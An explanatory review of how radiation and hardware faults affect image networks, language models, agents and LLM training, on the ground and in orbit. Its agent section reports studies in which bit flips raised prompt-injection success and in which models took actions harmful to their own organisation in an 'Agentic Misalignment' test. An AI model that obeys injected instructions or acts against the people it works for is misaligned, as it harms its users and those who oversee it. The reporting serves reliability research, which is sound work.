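A vision transformer splits an image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 of these networks on two generations of Nvidia GPU, with more than 70 hours of beam time. According to a summary in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026), error-correcting code reduced but did not eliminate silent errors, and may have increased crashes. Upsets in the warp scheduler or shared memory could produce infinities, invalid numbers or very large values, which led to wrong classifications.

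On the Coral TPU, which calculates with 8-bit integers, few silent errors changed the classification. To find which part of the network was responsible when one did, Coelho and Bodmann's team irradiated the parts separately, saved the corrupted outputs and later fed them into the complete network. The transformer layers had the most errors, but these rarely changed the classification. The step that converts pixels into patches had fewer errors, but 15% to 20% of them caused a misclassification. This step needs relatively little computation, so running it twice would add little overhead.

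Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, found that TPU faults also corrupt rectangular blocks of a layer's output. The team built these patterns into a software fault injector, whose predicted failure rates were on average within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results.

The choice of images can matter as much as the choice of fault. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, irradiated GPUs running two vision transformers. Images that the networks had classified correctly but with very low confidence produced 7.79 times as many critical errors as random images. The average cross-section for the low-confidence images was 8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres, which corresponds to one misclassification in about 200,000 hours at cruising altitude.

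The ratio of 7.79 is imprecise, because the published fluence implies only about 27 critical errors for each low-confidence set and two to five for a typical random set. But software injection across all the correctly classified images showed the same trend, with faults changing the answer about 51% of the time for low-confidence images and 1.5% for high-confidence ones. A beam test on random images may therefore badly underestimate failures when the network's confidence is already low. Testing every image is impractical, since an hour of beam time for each of the 50,000 images in a standard validation set would take 5.7 years.

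### A spiking network on a flash-based FPGA

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a spiking neural network, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. The network recognises handwritten digits and runs on an FPGA that keeps its configuration in flash memory, which resists upsets. The neutron beam could therefore flip bits in the SRAM that held the weights without changing the circuit.

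With learning switched off, any change in the weights had to come from the beam. The researchers counted 492 flipped bits at a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹ particles per square centimetre:

492 ÷ (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres

The memory had 262,144 bits, so the cross-section was about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, with a statistical uncertainty of about 9%. This is 1.5 times the value for *Trikarenos* and a third of the value Dyer and colleagues used in 2018. At cruising altitude, this memory would have one upset about every 40,000 hours. The 25-megabyte network in the earlier example would have one every 52 hours if it were stored in the same kind of memory.

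Accuracy stayed at about 82% in runs of roughly 20 minutes, but this is only weak evidence of fault tolerance. The network used just 10,240 of the bits, and the researchers estimated that one of those flipped about every 20 minutes, so a typical run had about one flip that could affect accuracy.

The team also did six runs of about four hours each while the network kept learning. In two of them, accuracy suddenly collapsed. Simulated flips in the weights, at the rate measured in the beam, mostly caused a gradual decline, so the researchers suspect the collapses began elsewhere in the processor. Learning may also have made the damage worse, but they did not have enough beam time to test this by repeating the long runs with learning off.

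The six runs were equivalent to about 67 million hours at cruising altitude, so such a collapse might occur once in 34 million flight hours. This estimate is based on only two events, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

### What a beam test leaves out

A beam test counts wrong outputs but usually can't show which circuit failed. Hari and colleagues could trace an error to a single instruction, but they still had to infer from the pattern of wrong values whether the fault began in the arithmetic or in fetching the instruction. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) combines beam tests of TPUs with hardware simulation and software fault injection to follow a fault from the circuit to the network's answer.

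Paolo Rech is an author of many of these beam studies, so they are not fully independent. However, *Probing Weaknesses in GPU Reliability Assessment*, by a different group, also found that popular software methods can give different results from an analysis that includes the hardware.

Each measured rate applies to one chip running one program. On the V100, ordinary matrix multiplication had about twice as many silent errors with 32-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Using the GPU's tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, lowered the rate for 16-bit numbers but raised it by about 20% for 32-bit ones. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times YOLO's rate of silent errors.

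To protect commercially sensitive information, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also published only relative rates, which an aircraft designer can't convert into failures per flight hour. Their results cover errors in the GPU itself but not in its main memory, where a large network keeps most of its weights.

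## How do soft errors affect language models and agents?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas an image classifier processes an image once and gives an answer. The model chooses each token based on everything it has written so far, so if a soft error changes one token, the model continues from the wrong token. An agent is a language model that also uses tools, such as a banking or messaging service, so a wrong token can lead to a wrong action.

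Researchers have studied these effects mainly by injecting faults in software. The failure percentages they report apply only once a fault has occurred. To estimate failures per hour, an engineer would have to multiply these percentages by the rate of upsets that get past the hardware's error correction.

### How an error carries forward

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and produces the first token of its answer. It then produces the remaining tokens one by one, which is called decoding. Its attention layers, which draw on earlier tokens, save intermediate results in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. An error can therefore affect later tokens through a wrong token in the text. It can also affect them through wrong values in the cache, even when every token so far is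 correct. A flipped bit in a weight can affect later tokens in both ways, because the model uses the weight again for each token.

*Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, a set of slides by Yang, includes a maths problem that a model got wrong after an injected fault. The problem asks how many years ago Raymond's son was born, given that Raymond was 23 at the time and is six years older than Samantha, who is now 31. The model should have added 6 to 31 to get Raymond's age, 37, then subtracted 23 to get 14. Instead, it subtracted 6 from 31 to get 25, and although the rest of its arithmetic was correct, its answer was 2. In another example, a faulty model wrote only exclamation marks.

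In language models, as in image classifiers, a wrong weight tends to do more damage than a single wrong calculation, and Yang shows how this happens. Each token is a row of numbers in a matrix. One invalid weight puts an invalid value in every row, and the next layer spreads the invalid values across the whole matrix. One wrong calculation affects a single row at first, although attention layers can later pass the error to other tokens.

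Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults into several open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. Writing tasks suffered more than multiple-choice questions, where the model only scored fixed options. Feeding generated text back into the model can spread errors, but it can also help repair them. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more reliable at maths, because it could recover from wrong tokens along the way.

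### The most vulnerable stages and layers

Huang, Di and Li (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026) tested three open models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, on thirteen tasks. They flipped one bit per run, in either an activation or a weight, and repeated each test ten times per question. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on three of the tasks.

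| Task | No fault | Flip during prefill (activation / weight) | Flip at the first token (activation / weight) | Flip during decoding (activation / weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 83.7% | 82.8% / 82.1% | 79.5% / 83.1% | 83.7% / 83.7% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 61.2% | 60.4% / 59.3% | 60.0% / 59.0% | 60.5% / 60.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | 42.4% | 40.2% / 38.2% | 38.5% / 37.4% | 42.0% / 41.9% |

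The first token is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question, so an activation error does the most harm there and later faults do none. In maths and programming tasks, weight faults usually did more damage than activation errors because they persisted while the model wrote.

The decoding figures for maths and programming may understate the danger, because the researchers picked the step at random and many tokens matter little. In one maths problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Faults at most of these steps hardly affected accuracy, but at two steps they lowered it by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that such steps produce numbers used in the calculation, which would fit Yang's example.

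These models are stacks of 28 to 32 similar blocks, and the last three or four blocks were the most vulnerable. Microsoft's Phi answered science questions with 81.3% to 82.2% accuracy when the fault was in one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% when it was in one of the last three. The gap is small but plausible, since an error near the end has fewer layers left to dampen it.

Within the last block, the down-projection, a layer that compresses a long list of values into a shorter one, was the most vulnerable to faults. A fault there cut Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues argue that compression concentrates an error while expansion dilutes it. This is plausible, but they compared only a handful of components, which also differ in ways other than size.

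The models used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and flips in the highest exponent bit were again the most harmful. They reduced Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, compared with 80.5% to 92.9% for flips in the other bits. Phi's fault-free accuracy is well below 92.9%, so the figures must be noisy or come from a different set of questions, but 62.8% is still far below the rest.

Across all thirteen tasks, Phi averaged 65.5% without faults, 64.0% after one flip in a weight and 61.9% after two flips in the same weight. Two flips caused slightly more than double the loss of one. This is roughly what one would expect if a few bits cause most of the damage, since two flips are twice as likely to hit one of them.

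Researchers disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, withstand weight faults better than ordinary models. In tests on multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues found that they did, because many faults hit parameters that were not in use, while Sun and colleagues found the opposite. Sun's team flipped two bits instead of one and tested a different model. Huang's mixture-of-experts model was also eleven times larger than the ordinary model in the comparison. These differences could explain the disagreement.

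### Crashes and wrong values on a GPU

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* examines bit flips in the registers of a real Nvidia GPU as it ran six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average. Eight flips in one run raised this to 85.6%, mostly through crashes, but radiation would very rarely cause so many at once.

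Most of the crashes involved illegal memory accesses. The researchers also traced 200 silent errors to their causes and found that 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one case, a flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. In another, the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong place in memory.

For 32-bit values, a flip in the highest exponent bit caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with under 1% for the low-order bits. The crash rate depended much less on which bit flipped. The most vulnerable component was the final layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible token. In the smallest Qwen model, more than 18% of errors in that layer's output changed the answer.

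Maths was among the least affected tasks in the GPU study, whereas Sun and colleagues found that reasoning tasks were affected most. The GPU study used only one question or passage from each dataset, so it is weak evidence about how tasks compare.

### From faulty reasoning to gibberish

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, corrupted between one in 10¹² and one in 10⁴ of a model's weight bits and sorted the wrong answers into four types. On competition maths, most wrong answers at the lowest error rates were fluent but had faulty reasoning. At higher rates, some answers switched to another language or stopped early, and at the highest rates the models produced meaningless tokens. The change was more abrupt in programming, where faulty logic was the main problem up to an error rate of one in 10⁹ and every wrong answer above that rate was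 gibberish.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so a bit-flip rate of 10⁻⁹ means about 110 flips at once, around seven of them in the highest exponent bit. The model's collapse at that rate is unsurprising. At a rate of 10⁻¹², about nine runs in ten would have no flips, so many of the reasoning errors were probably mistakes the model would have made without any flips.

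At the DRAM upset rate in Ziegler's example, particles would also take nearly 500 flight hours to cause 110 flips in a model of this size without error correction. So for radiation, the effects of one or two flips matter much more than the collapse at high error rates.

### Flips in a shared cache

Many services put the same instructions at the start of every request. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, keeps one copy of the KV cache for those instructions and reuses it for each request. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped one bit in this shared copy and then sent 100 requests. The flip changed later answers as often as earlier ones but did not affect requests with different instructions. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the text coherent.

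Yamamoto and Matsuura were concerned about attackers who flip bits deliberately, but they injected the flips in software, so the results apply equally to a flip caused by a particle. Their follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), measured how many of the changed answers were actually wrong. These are the results for a flip in the highest mantissa bit, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without a fault:

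| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A programmer can write a correct function in many ways, but a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. The trivia share falls to 47% if misspelled or reworded answers count as correct. Grouping the multiple-choice requests differently made 1.5% of answers wrong even without a fault, so part of the 3.8% may come from the model's ordinary sensitivity to tiny numerical changes.

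Bit flips did nearly all their harm on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. In the trivia test, these were 11% of the questions and accounted for all the harm. It would therefore be hard for a monitor that checks only the answers to distinguish errors caused by flipped bits from ordinary mistakes.

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose checking the cache instead. Their software computes a checksum for each block of the cache when storing it, and verifies the checksum before each use. It caught all 120 injected flips with no false alarms. It did not measurably slow the model when requests came one at a time, but the overhead could be higher with many simultaneous requests or on a GPU with separate memory.

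### Four proposed mitigations

Huang and colleagues propose four changes to the software that runs a model:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | Uses 8-bit integers in the vulnerable down-projection layers | With a fault, Phi's accuracy on science questions rose from 81.8% to 83.0%; without one, it fell from 85.2% to 84.4% |
| Selective checksums | Checks matrix multiplications only in the more vulnerable layers | Prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while checking about 31% of the multiplication work |
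| Dual first token | Generates the first token twice and starts again if the two differ | Caught 82.2% of harmful faults; the first token took 3.37% longer |
| More examples in the prompt | Shows the model up to ten solved questions before the real one | With a fault, accuracy on science questions rose from 78.5% to 81.8% |

Mixed precision is hard to justify for rare faults because it lowers accuracy on every fault-free run. On these figures, it would raise overall accuracy only if at least about 40% of runs had a fault. Generating the first token twice adds much less overhead, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on faults in calculations. A flipped weight would often produce the same wrong token both times, so comparing the two tokens would not reveal the error.

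The checksums have a similar gap. They compare two ways of calculating the same total, and both use the weights in memory. If a weight was already wrong, the totals would normally still agree. The checksums therefore protect the multiplication, but stored weights need a separate check.

### What happens to an agent

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,814 agent runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault. In each faulted run, the researchers flipped two random bits in one weight and left the weight wrong until the run ended. The tools and the rest of the software worked normally. The three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, have 27 to 30 billion parameters, considerably more than most models in the other studies.

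The two flips represent memory errors that common error-correcting codes can detect within a word but cannot correct. An agent would therefore normally keep using the corrupted weight only if its memory lacked this protection or the system ignored the warning.

The largest set of runs used HomeBench, in which a model turns household instructions into commands for smart devices. Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while its average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Most of the extra output came from what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. Across all three sets of tasks, these storms accounted for 96% of the additional tokens, so a typical faulted run produced only slightly more tokens than a normal one.

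HomeBench allows the model only one turn, while AgentDojo tests agents that use tools over several turns, so they have a chance to notice a mistake. After sending a malformed tool call (one the tool cannot accept, for example because a parameter is wrong), agents sometimes saw that their action had not taken effect, or compared the call with the tool's specification, and then sent a corrected version.

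| Model | Token storms | Tasks completed after a storm | Malformed tool calls | Tasks completed after a malformed call | Tasks completed overall, without and with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0% → 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0% → 28.4% |

The recovery rates of 3.3% to 25.9% look less poor given that these agents completed only 32% to 56% of the tasks even without faults. The recovery rate for token storms was zero partly because the test ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A system that restarted the turn might recover from a brief fault, but if the fault had flipped a bit in a weight, it would also have to reload the model.

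Rubey and colleagues do not report how often malformed calls occurred in fault-free runs, so it is unclear how many of them the faults caused. Qwen3.8 made by far the most malformed calls, yet it completed more tasks with faults than without. Random faults are unlikely to improve an agent's performance, so this difference of six percentage points is probably due to chance. The smaller declines in the other two models could also be due to chance.

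After some faults, the agent still wrote fluently and its actions were correctly formatted but wrong. Examples include a misread number, an unjustified change to a payment and a report sent to the wrong recipient. A format check would miss all of these. Rubey and colleagues do not estimate how common such errors are.

### Security and harmful behaviour

AgentDojo also tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as a message. On average, random faults barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8 and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite. These figures cover only runs in which the agent completed its task and received the hidden instructions, so an agent that broke down did not count as secure.

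Averaging results across faults can obscure a single dangerous one. Rubey and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 on every AgentDojo task with a fault that had previously led it to obey an attacker. Attack success rose from 31% without the fault to 43% with it, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same (56% and 58%). On tasks involving the messaging service Slack, attack success rose from 57% to 92%.

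The team chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so it is not typical. The paper gives no run counts for these percentages. If each overall figure came from 100 runs, a 12-point rise would be only borderline evidence. The rise on the Slack tasks is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the most striking result from one part of the test. A fault like this would be particularly hard to notice because the agent would keep doing its job as well as before.

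The third test, Agentic Misalignment, puts a model in situations where it could harm the organisation it works for. With faults, the share of runs with harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite.

The percentages are consistent with 18 fault-free runs and about 90 faulted runs per model, too few to show whether faults make harmful behaviour more or less likely. If those counts are right, Qwen3.6 acted harmfully in 6 of 18 runs without a fault and about 38 of 90 with one. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of more than 30. Each of the other two models acted harmfully in only one fault-free run. Reliably detecting a nine-point rise, about the size of the one seen in Qwen3.6, would take roughly 460 runs in each condition.

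Yamamoto and Matsuura's comparison was cleaner because their model always gave the same output when nothing had changed, so any difference had to come from the flip. In their follow-up study, they told the model to refuse medical questions and flipped one bit in the cached instructions. With 11 of 30 flips, the model refused at least one request and then gave medical information anyway, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. This happened in 12 of 2,670 trials, and all 12 involved the same two of the 100 requests.

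## How much does radiation matter in data centres and in orbit?

A computer on the ground is exposed to far fewer energetic neutrons than one in flight, but training a large language model can use ten thousand chips for months, and at that scale silent data corruption is routine. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Google estimated that an error of this kind occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to such errors. Defective or ageing chips probably cause most of them. Radiation seems to cause a few per cent at most on the ground, but in orbit it would probably be the main cause.

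### Telling an upset from a defect

A particle strike and a defect can both make a chip return a wrong number without warning. Engineers look for a defect by repeating the calculation on the same machine, because a defective chip keeps making errors, whereas the next particle strike will probably hit a different chip.

A defective chip may repeat its error only after many reruns of the same calculation. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. When the researchers replayed the calculation that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. An error that does not recur is therefore weak evidence of a particle strike.

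The pattern of wrong bits also does little to show whether radiation or a hardware defect caused an error. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), and single flipped bits made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors. Beam tests have shown that one neutron can also corrupt many bits.

A chip that works when new may develop a defect later. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. The number of errors reported by the GPUs' error-correcting code did not correlate with the silent errors, so engineers could not use it to find the defective chips.

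### What fleet studies can attribute to radiation

In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) studied double-bit errors on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs' error-correcting code can detect these errors but not correct them. Between January 2020 and May 2022, 295 of these errors occurred, on only 112 GPUs. Of those GPUs, 33 had more than one error, and they accounted for 216 of the errors. If the errors had struck at random, only one or two GPUs would have had more than one.

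At most about 112 of the 295 errors, one for each affected GPU, could therefore plausibly have come from particle strikes. The true number is probably much lower, because Oles and colleagues call cosmic radiation a rare cause and consider charge leaking between neighbouring cells more likely, though they leave the root cause open. Their study also covers only a small part of radiation's effects on memory, since a particle usually flips one bit in a word and Summit's error-correcting code corrected those errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) points out that Summit's GPUs are also an older generation without row remapping, which replaces faulty rows of memory with spare ones.

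Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, compared memory errors on two computer clusters in Barcelona with neutron counts from a monitor elsewhere in Spain. The larger cluster, MareNostrum 3, had 4.5 million corrected errors and 71 uncorrected ones in 25 months. The researchers found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors.

That result is not very surprising. At the DRAM error rate in Ziegler's example, MareNostrum 3 would have had about 71,000 errors from cosmic rays, or 1.6% of the total, and a small change in that number would be almost impossible to see. The team also looked at errors that occurred only once in a cell, with no others in the same row or column, and again found no link. This is better evidence, because upsets should make up a larger share of those errors. But the neutron count changed only moderately over the period, and the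 site is only 100 metres above sea level. Boixaderas and colleagues want others to repeat the analysis at higher altitudes.

The best evidence about silent errors in training comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). ByteDance ran the paper's detection software during 35 million GPU-hours of training. The software checks some calculations against a checksum and others against a second run, so it can catch one-off upsets as well as defects. It found 18 silent errors on 13 GPUs, and all 18 were reproducible on the same GPUs, which leaves none to attribute to radiation. Only three caused an obvious failure, such as an invalid result that stopped training.

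A hardware defect can look like a radiation-induced upset. In one case, a single bit flipped in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside the processor, and the error-correcting code did not report the error. One would expect a particle to flip a single bit, but this machine had repeated memory errors, which suggest a defect. The case also conflicts with the view of Zheng and colleagues, who work with the same company's clusters, that error correction rules out memory as a source of silent errors.

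The studies by Ma and Zheng cannot show what share of errors radiation causes, because both teams selected hardware already known to be faulty. A healthy chip hit by one particle would have passed its next test, so neither team would have included it.

### A rough estimate for the ground

Upsets may still happen even though ByteDance found none in 35 million GPU-hours. Google has tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam, and *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) gives the chip's cross-sections. Those for silent memory errors and failures in the processor itself add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres per chip. At the sea-level flux of 13 particles per square centimetre per hour, that is one event every 50 million chip-hours. At that rate, ByteDance would have expected 0.7 events during its test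 and had about a one in two chance of seeing none.

| Cause | Chip-hours per event | Time between events on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Defects, from ByteDance's 18 errors | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| Radiation at sea level, from Google's beam test | 50 million | 7 months |

On these figures, radiation causes about 4% of silent errors. The estimate applies results from one company's chip to another's and treats protons as equivalent to neutrons, so it could be several times too high or too low. It also counts some processor failures that would not have been silent.

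Radiation has an even smaller share in Meta's figures. A summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database* puts silent corruption at one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft errors from cosmic rays. The summary gives no time period for either number, so only the ratio is of much use.

### What one corrupted gradient does

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples and calculates its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, it calculates the gradient, which indicates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A program called the optimiser then adjusts the weights. Large runs split the examples between groups of GPUs and average their gradients, so one corrupted gradient can affect every copy of the model.

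The damage depends on how the optimiser uses the gradient. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, where g is the latest gradient:

m = 0.9 × (previous m) + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × (previous v) + 0.001 × g²

It then changes the weight in proportion to m ÷ √v. With a steady gradient this ratio is 1. If a fault makes one gradient a million times too large, the ratio is only 0.1 ÷ √0.001, or about 3.2, so the first wrong step is fairly small. The larger problem is that v is now about a billion times too large and shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so the weight will hardly move for most of the next 20,000 steps. If the gradient is above about 10¹⁹, its square is too large for the number format and becomes infinite. Then v stays infinite and the weight stops changing.

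Most large training runs prevent this with gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds a limit. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that if the gradient's size is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, so every gradient becomes zero. That step's work from all the GPUs is lost, and the weights change only because of what remains in m. An invalid value is worse, because it can spread through the weights and halt training. Engineers then have to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state.

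### When a run recovers

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the forward pass usually caused a brief disturbance at most, while faults in the backward pass corrupted the gradient directly and did much more harm. The table shows the loss (lower is better) of their smallest, 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps.

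| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| One step | 4.30 |
| Nine steps in a row | 4.35 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A particle strike in the arithmetic resembles a fault in one step, from which the model recovered completely within 500 steps. The later rows are closer to a badly defective chip, because the next fault arrives before the model has recovered. The comparison leaves out flips that produce invalid values, which stop a run at once.

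In longer tests of 10,000 steps, faults arrived about once every 100 steps and each lasted up to five steps. All three models ended with a higher loss than without faults, equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. The researchers then added a detector for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeated any step it flagged. This brought the loss back to normal and slowed training by about 1%. They switched the fault off for the repeated step, which is realistic for a particle strike but optimistic for a defective chip.

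### When it settles on different weights

Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, pairing each with a healthy machine running exactly the same training. The errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size in any step. During training from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights gradually diverged.

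One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to drift. The weights drifted about as fast on most of the other machines, although some made errors far more often. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) determines how far the paths diverge. If so, a single particle strike could change the final weights.

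A faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model much less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further for particular tasks, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The models' answers differed no more than they would have if the training examples had come in a different order.

The exceptions came from spikes in the loss. On a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on three faulty machines. Two of the models recovered and scored about 90%, close to the healthy machine's result. The third spike came near the end of training, and that model got every question wrong. The timing of a spike matters, and *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, another study on defective hardware, found that the harm also depends strongly on how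 stable the training is.

### Radiation in orbit

A satellite has no atmosphere to shield it. The Earth's magnetic field traps energetic protons in belts around the planet, and satellites in low orbit pass through the lowest part of these belts over the South Atlantic. Heavy ions, such as iron nuclei, also reach satellites intact, whereas the atmosphere breaks up nearly all of them before they reach an airliner. A heavy ion can upset a circuit without first hitting a nucleus in the chip.

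Radiation in orbit also causes gradual damage. Charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers until the transistors no longer work properly. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate a dose of about 150 rads a year for a satellite in low orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. In their proton beam, that dose rate would correspond to about 160,000 protons per square centimetre per hour, 27 times the neutron flux at cruising altitude.

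Companies want to put AI chips in orbit mainly for the solar power. In the right orbit, a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy as on Earth and needs less battery storage because it is almost always in sunlight, according to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Satellites also collect more data than they can analyse on board, and commercial accelerators are much faster than earlier space computers. Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026) describes one Nvidia H100 as roughly 100 times more powerful than anything previously used in orbit.

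### Google's proton-beam tests

Project Suncatcher is Google's plan for groups of satellites carrying its TPUs. To test whether these chips could survive, Google put a Trillium data-centre TPU and its host computer in a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran memory and arithmetic tests and a transformer model.

Accumulated dose was not a serious problem. The HBM began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the 750 rads expected over a five-year mission. One chip received 15,000 rads with no permanent failure that the researchers could attribute to the dose. Soft errors and crashes were much more frequent. The table converts the paper's doses into rates, assuming 150 rads a year.

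| What went wrong | Average dose per event | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| HBM error that the code detected but could not correct | 44 rads | 3.4 a year per chip |
| Wrong data from HBM with no warning | 107 rads | 1.4 a year per chip |
| Failure in the TPU's logic or on-chip memory | 150 rads | 1 a year per chip |
| Host crash linked to its main memory | 400 rads | One every 2.7 years per host |
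| Host crash linked to its processor | 450 rads | One every 3 years per host |
| System-level crash | 5,000 rads | One every 33 years per chip |

Google estimates that uncorrectable memory errors would spoil about one inference in 10 million, which it considers probably acceptable. With roughly three such errors a year, this rate corresponds to about one inference per second on each chip. If each inference took longer, a larger share would fail.

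Training is a harder case, and Google says the effect on it needs further study. On 10,000 chips in orbit, silent memory errors would occur about every 38 minutes, compared with every eight days for the defects ByteDance found on the ground. If a training step took ten seconds, a silent error would occur about every 225 steps. Many would hit harmless bits or data the program never reads again, so the loss of progress would probably be smaller than in the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues. But a flip in a stored weight or in one of the optimiser's running averages could affect many later steps, a case those tests did not cover.

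The silent-error rate is the least certain of the important figures, because it comes from 84 events in one test run. The beam also contained only protons. A heavy ion can leave a denser track than the fragments that a proton knocks out of silicon, so it might cause more upsets per particle or a latch-up that destroys the chip. An average yearly dose also does not show the peaks during solar storms and during passes over the South Atlantic.

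### Accelerators already in orbit

Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025. According to Observer, the company says it trained a language model on the works of Shakespeare and ran one of Google's models in orbit. Its chief executive says the spacecraft has performed better than the company could have hoped.

Even if these claims are accurate, they are weak evidence about radiation. At the rates in Google's tests, one chip would have an uncorrectable memory error about every three and a half months and a silent error about every eight and a half months, so a short training run would most likely finish without either. Measuring error rates would take months of continuous checking, preferably on several chips.

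Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) reports that Kepler Communications has Nvidia's compact Jetson Orin computers on its satellites, where the company says they manage and route data. This supports using commercial hardware in orbit, but a small computer is a much smaller target for radiation than a data-centre GPU with its large memory.

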